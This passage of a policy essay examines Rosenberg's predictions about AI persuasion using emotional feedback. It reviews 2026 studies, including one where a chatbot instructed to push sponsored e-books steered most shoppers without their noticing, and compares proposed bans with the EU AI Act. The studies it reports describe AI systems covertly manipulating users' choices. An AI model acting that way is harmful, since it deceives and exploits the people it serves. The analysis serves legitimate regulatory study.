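This supports Rosenberg's prediction that AI will out-persuade people, but for a different reason from the one he stresses. The AI could not see anyone's face, and it won by supplying more information, which is an example of what he calls information asymmetry. It was also more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But the canvassers had to work by text too, so they could not watch how people reacted, as they would on a doorstep. The experiment does not show who would win face to face, where both the AI and the canvassers could see people's reactions.

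AI can also sell things without seeing the customer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When they used an ordinary search page that put sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% picked a sponsored title. When they used a chatbot told to promote those titles, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four of those shoppers reported noticing any bias. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the share only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

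Sponsors usually care more about what people do than what they believe, and changing each may take different tactics. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how well different AI approaches changed attitudes and how well they changed behaviour. In one of its experiments, focusing on information was among the best ways to change minds but the worst way to get people to sign a petition. So the advantage in information may matter less for a seller than it did in the debates. Something other than information must move people to act, and emotional signals might help an agent find out what it is, but these experiments did not test that.

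### Experiments with emotional feedback

To test Rosenberg's central claim, researchers would have to have the same AI try to persuade people with and without access to their faces, voices or bodies, changing nothing else. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

The closest study comes from Adelaide University. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) put 24 people in virtual reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received measurements after each turn, mainly of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied. Participants learned about this only halfway through the study.

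Before they knew, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. The differences are large for such a small study.

But when the researchers turned sensing on, they also told the model to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt. These instructions may have changed how it argued, whatever the measurements showed. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained question marks, compared with 92% when sensing was off. It may have been more convincing simply because it made more statements.

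A preliminary test shows that the model did use the data. Judges compared replies that the model had written with and without the measurements and the instructions. They saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both, in 38 when it had only the instructions, and in 7 when it had only the data. But adapting a reply to somebody's pulse doesn't necessarily make it more persuasive. A better control would give the model the same instructions with another person's heart rate and pupil data. If it persuaded people just as well, then using their own data had not made it more persuasive.

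Once participants knew about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in persuasiveness ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants may have resisted once they knew, but they always learned about the sensing at the halfway point, so tiredness or practice might also explain the drop. The chatbot's advantage did not clearly drop when measured by participants' opinions. One participant said that even after being told, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

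Wei and colleagues did not check whether the model correctly judged anyone's emotions. If a better-controlled experiment confirmed their result, it would support Rosenberg's claim about adjustment but not his claim that AI reads people accurately.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with an AI about feminism. The AI moved opinions towards whichever side it argued, and had more effect when it argued for feminism. The researchers varied the AI's position but not its access to the listener's tone of voice, so they didn't test whether detecting emotion makes a talking AI more persuasive.

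### Emma

The Adelaide team deliberately left out an avatar, so their experiment did not test emotional asymmetry either. But avatars that people can talk to face to face are already available. Nuance Labs opened a public preview of one, Emma, on 9 November 2026. Emma has the face and voice of the actor Courtney Goffney, who licensed them to the company. Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026) reports in *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway* that the company counted more than a million conversations with Emma and a second avatar, Nora, in the first two weeks.

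Nuance Labs describes its work as "building face-to-face AI interaction that feels human". This claim is about how the avatar comes across and leaves open whether Emma analyses the user's expression or tone of voice. Courquet-Lesaulnier suspects the company will eventually want something from its users, but she reports no case of Emma selling or promoting anything.

Courquet-Lesaulnier's article shows how readily people look for feelings in an artificial face. When a user asked Emma to say the letter A 100 times, a software fault made its eyes twist and its voice swing between a growl and a squeal, which frightened people who saw the video. Courquet-Lesaulnier found Emma's expression eager to please but slightly menacing, and her son asked her to turn it off. Both reacted to the face, as Rosenberg expects people to, but the face did not make either of them trust Emma.

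## The restrictions he proposes and the law as it stands

An agent has to sense a person's reactions to run the loop, and the loop is weaker if the agent cannot store them. Rosenberg has proposed rules on sensing and storage, a ban on using people's reactions to persuade them, and several disclosure duties. His proposals have changed over the years, and some are much broader than others.

### From sensing to use

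In December 2022 Rosenberg gave an interview to Guernsey's data protection authority (ODPA), published as *Real guardrails in immersive technologies*. He said headset makers track faces for a good reason, so that people's avatars can show their expressions to each other. But a platform could use the same data to monitor emotions and target people, and he thought only regulation could allow the first use and prevent the second.

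In his workshop paper four months later, Rosenberg urged regulators to consider banning platforms from "closing the loop" around people for persuasive purposes. For example, he suggested barring platforms from tracking emotional reactions in real time through voice, face or other biometrics. Compliance with such a rule is fairly easy to check, because an inspector can find out whether an app uses the camera more easily than what it does with the pictures. The rule might still allow an avatar to copy its owner's smile, since that doesn't require knowing what the owner feels. Read literally, though, it would stop a tutor from watching for frustration.

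In the chapter he posted in January 2026, Rosenberg focuses on use. He says the most direct approach is to ban real-time feedback loops that optimise persuasion. He also asks for limits on tracking and using emotional data, and for clear notice to the people monitored. A platform could therefore still read a face, within limits, but could not adjust a sales pitch in response.

He set out exceptions in his essay of the same month. He wrote that agents should not form closed loops to talk people into anything they did not explicitly ask for help with. Even when people have asked, Rosenberg would allow such influence only in medicine, health and education, case by case and with an opt-in. An assistant asked to talk someone out of impulse buying could not adapt its arguments to their reactions, because shopping isn't on his list. Rosenberg said in 2025 that he wanted narrow rules. The chapter's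 ban fits that description better than the essay's, which would affect almost any commercial adviser that adapts its persuasion to the user.

### Storage

In *Conversational Agents*, Rosenberg suggests banning the storage of data on how individuals respond to different conversational styles or persuasive tactics. He adds in the chapter that augmented reality platforms must monitor their users' location and behaviour to work, but don't need to keep the data and should not be allowed to.

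The earlier example of a sensor that is right 60% of the time gives a rough idea of what a storage ban would achieve. With 25 readings, the agent chose the better tactic about 85% of the time. Suppose it gets one reading per turn and must forget them all after a seven-turn conversation:

P(4 or more right) = Σ C(7, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(7−k), for k from 4 to 7, ≈ 0.71

The AI would now choose correctly about 71% of the time, and would start the next conversation with nothing it had learned about the customer in this one. It would also lose the purchase records that might show that a particular customer smiles when uncomfortable. The company could still learn what works on people in general by training a model on thousands of conversations, without keeping a file on anyone.

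One drawback of restricting such records is that good teachers keep them too. A tutoring program stores a pupil's response to a conversational style when it notes that the pupil learns better from worked examples than from definitions.

### Disclosure

Rosenberg wants users to be told when their emotions are being monitored. He also wants virtual spokespersons to look different from real people, announce when they are promoting something, and name the sponsor. Virtual objects that advertise a product could glow or shimmer. He would ban any avatar that copies features of the user's face to win trust.

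In the Guernsey interview, Rosenberg argued for disclosure on the grounds that people can be sceptical of an advertisement if they know it is one. The e-book experiment suggests that disclosure may not help much, since a warning and a label made little difference to how many shoppers chose a sponsored title.

### The EU AI Act

In an undated essay for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, Rosenberg complained that the European Union's AI Act dealt with these issues only "peripherally" and never mentioned conversational AI. The Act now in force has rules for systems that talk with people, but it does not ban persuasive feedback loops as such.

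The nearest equivalent to Rosenberg's proposed ban in the EU AI Act is point (a) of *Article 5*, which prohibits AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The prohibition applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the company need not have intended to manipulate anyone, which matters when software develops a tactic that nobody chose for it. But the harm condition excludes most everyday selling, and Rosenberg's ban has no such condition.

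Point (f) prohibits AI that infers emotions at work and in education, with an exception for medical and safety purposes, as *EU AI Act prohibited practices* sets out. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. In the Act's preamble, legislators justified the ban in point (f) partly by the power employers and schools have over people, and partly by doubts that software can infer emotions reliably. Rosenberg, by contrast, wants restrictions because he expects the software to read people too well.

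Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal, but paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 50*, the official text as amended, requires organisations that use such systems to inform the people exposed to them by the time the exposure begins. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The notice doesn't have to give the system's purpose, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A shop could tell customers that its assistant analyses their emotions without saying that it does so to sell them more.

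The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, in a list that Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works and meet requirements for accuracy and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In general, the duties will not apply to systems on the market by the new start date unless their design changes significantly.

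Rosenberg wants to forbid companies from keeping records of which tactics worked on a customer, but the AI Act does not specifically ban such records. The EU's general data protection law covers them as personal data and lets people object to profiling for direct marketing, after which the company must stop. But customers can object only if they know about the profiling, whereas Rosenberg's ban would apply whether or not they objected.

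The couple in Rosenberg's coffeehouse example would probably need a label under current law. The European Commission's definition of a deepfake includes simulated people who could plausibly exist and falsely appear real, and the AI Act requires whoever deploys a deepfake to disclose it by the time a person first sees or hears it. This requirement comes close to Rosenberg's proposal that promotional objects should look different from real ones. The Act does not require the label to name the carmaker, but the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000 already requires online advertising to identify the advertiser. Article 50(1) of the Act also requires that people know when they are interacting with an AI, but the Commission limits this to systems meant for a genuine two-way exchange, and the man only overhears the couple.

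### A shopping assistant that responds to a frown

Suppose an avatar on a clothing shop's website is showing a customer a €300 coat, and she has let it use her laptop camera. She frowns when she hears the price. The avatar stops praising the fabric and offers to let her pay in instalments.

If the software labels the frown as annoyance, it is an emotion recognition system. EU law allows it here because the customer isn't at work or in school, and an honest offer of instalments is not a manipulative technique. Even a lie, such as a claim that the price will double at midnight, might not break the ban in point (a), because overpaying for a coat is hardly significant harm, though other consumer law forbids such lies. Talking someone already in debt into a ruinous loan is more likely to break the ban. The Act also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Modulos' *EU AI Act prohibited practices*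 (2025) explains that this protects children, disabled people and people in social or economic difficulty. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that Article 5 requires a separate assessment of each case.

The shop might instead use software that never labels an emotion but has learned from past sales that offering instalments works well after a frown. The Act's definition, as summarised by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Recital 18 of the Act excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a frown, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The shop could argue that its software infers nothing. A regulator could reply that predicting whether the customer will buy amounts to inferring her intention. If the shop won, it would not have to give her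 the notice on emotion recognition or follow the high-risk rules for such systems.

The customer could also leave the camera off and type that the coat costs more than she wanted to spend. The avatar could then make the same offer without using biometric data.

| What the assistant does | EU rules on emotion recognition | Rosenberg's 2023 sensing example | Rosenberg's 2026 ban on persuasive loops |
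|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the frown as annoyance | Allow it, with notice | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Links frowns to sales without a label | Unclear | Probably forbids it | Forbids it |
| Responds to a typed complaint | Do not apply | Allows it | Forbids it if the software is optimising persuasion |

### Persuasion or help?

Suppose the avatar responds to the frown by showing the customer a cheaper coat. That could be good service, or a way to avoid losing the sale. Under Rosenberg's January 2026 test, it matters whether she explicitly asked for help with the goal, but "help me find a coat" is a vague request. A company could also write the request for her, by having her tick a box on the sign-up page to "discover products you'll love".

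Regulators might do better to examine what the company trained the software to maximise. If the target was sales, or sales of a sponsor's coats, the software has an influence objective even when it recommends something cheap. If the target was how well the coat matched her request, the change of pitch looks more like help. Many companies will want both, and this test would not settle those cases. But regulators wouldn't have to guess the motive behind a single remark, and a company usually has a record of what it trained its software to maximise.

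Tutoring and health support raise the same question, because a good tutor also persuades, for example by getting a discouraged pupil to try another problem. Rosenberg would allow an AI tutor to do this with an opt-in. EU law is stricter, since a school could not use a tutor that infers frustration from a pupil's face, even if the pupil agreed, unless the purpose was medical or safety-related. Yet a shop could use similar software to sell the same pupil trainers, provided that it gave notice and did not exploit the pupil's age in a harmful way. Rosenberg's exceptions seem better matched to the danger he describes, because they depend on what the loop is for. But an opt-in may mean little when a teacher asks for it, which is a good reason for the EU's stricter rule in schools.

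### Loops that need only words

A ban on biometrics would not affect the AI systems whose persuasive power is best supported by evidence. The AI that out-persuaded champion debaters and the chatbot that sold sponsored e-books both worked without facial data.

In his CEPA essay, Rosenberg closes this gap by asking regulators to bar AI from using people's verbal reactions, as well as their emotional ones, to persuade them. Taken literally, this would prevent an AI sales assistant from answering "that's too expensive" with any argument for the coat. Sales conversations would be hard to hold under that rule, but Rosenberg may accept that, since he would prefer to outlaw conversational advertising.

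A narrower rule could cover how the software chooses its replies. A chatbot in the *Science* study picked each reply for its predicted persuasive effect, unlike a chatbot giving ordinary answers. Regulators could forbid that method and still let chatbots respond to what people say. The benefit might be small, though, because the method made the chatbot only slightly more persuasive, and the AI could still persuade by supplying more information.

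### Enforcement

Customers may not notice a feedback loop even when they know about it, as one participant in the Adelaide experiment found. A regulator could test for one by showing recordings of the same customer, once with a neutral face and once frowning, to the shopping assistant and comparing its offers over many runs. A consistent difference would show that the assistant was using the customer's expression. To find out whether it was doing so to sell, the regulator would also need the company's training records.

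The EU has had little time to enforce its rules. In a 2026 review, the European Commission wrote that the rules on enforcing the Article 5 bans would apply only from 2 August 2026, and that member states were still designating the responsible authorities. National authorities will also handle most enforcement of Article 50's notice requirements, and the Commission puts the maximum fine for breaking Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office handles some cases, such as systems whose provider also built the underlying model. That could include smart glasses that run their maker's own AI.

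Rosenberg has long argued that regulators should act before companies depend on the practice. In the ODPA interview, he recalled policymakers asking how they could regulate the metaverse when they couldn't regulate social media. He answered that they had waited ten years too long with social media, whose business by then relied on tracking and targeting people. This is a good reason not to wait for conclusive evidence, but regulators who act early can target the wrong thing. If they had adopted only his 2023 example and barred platforms from tracking faces and voices, the text chatbots that have since proved persuasive would have been exempt.
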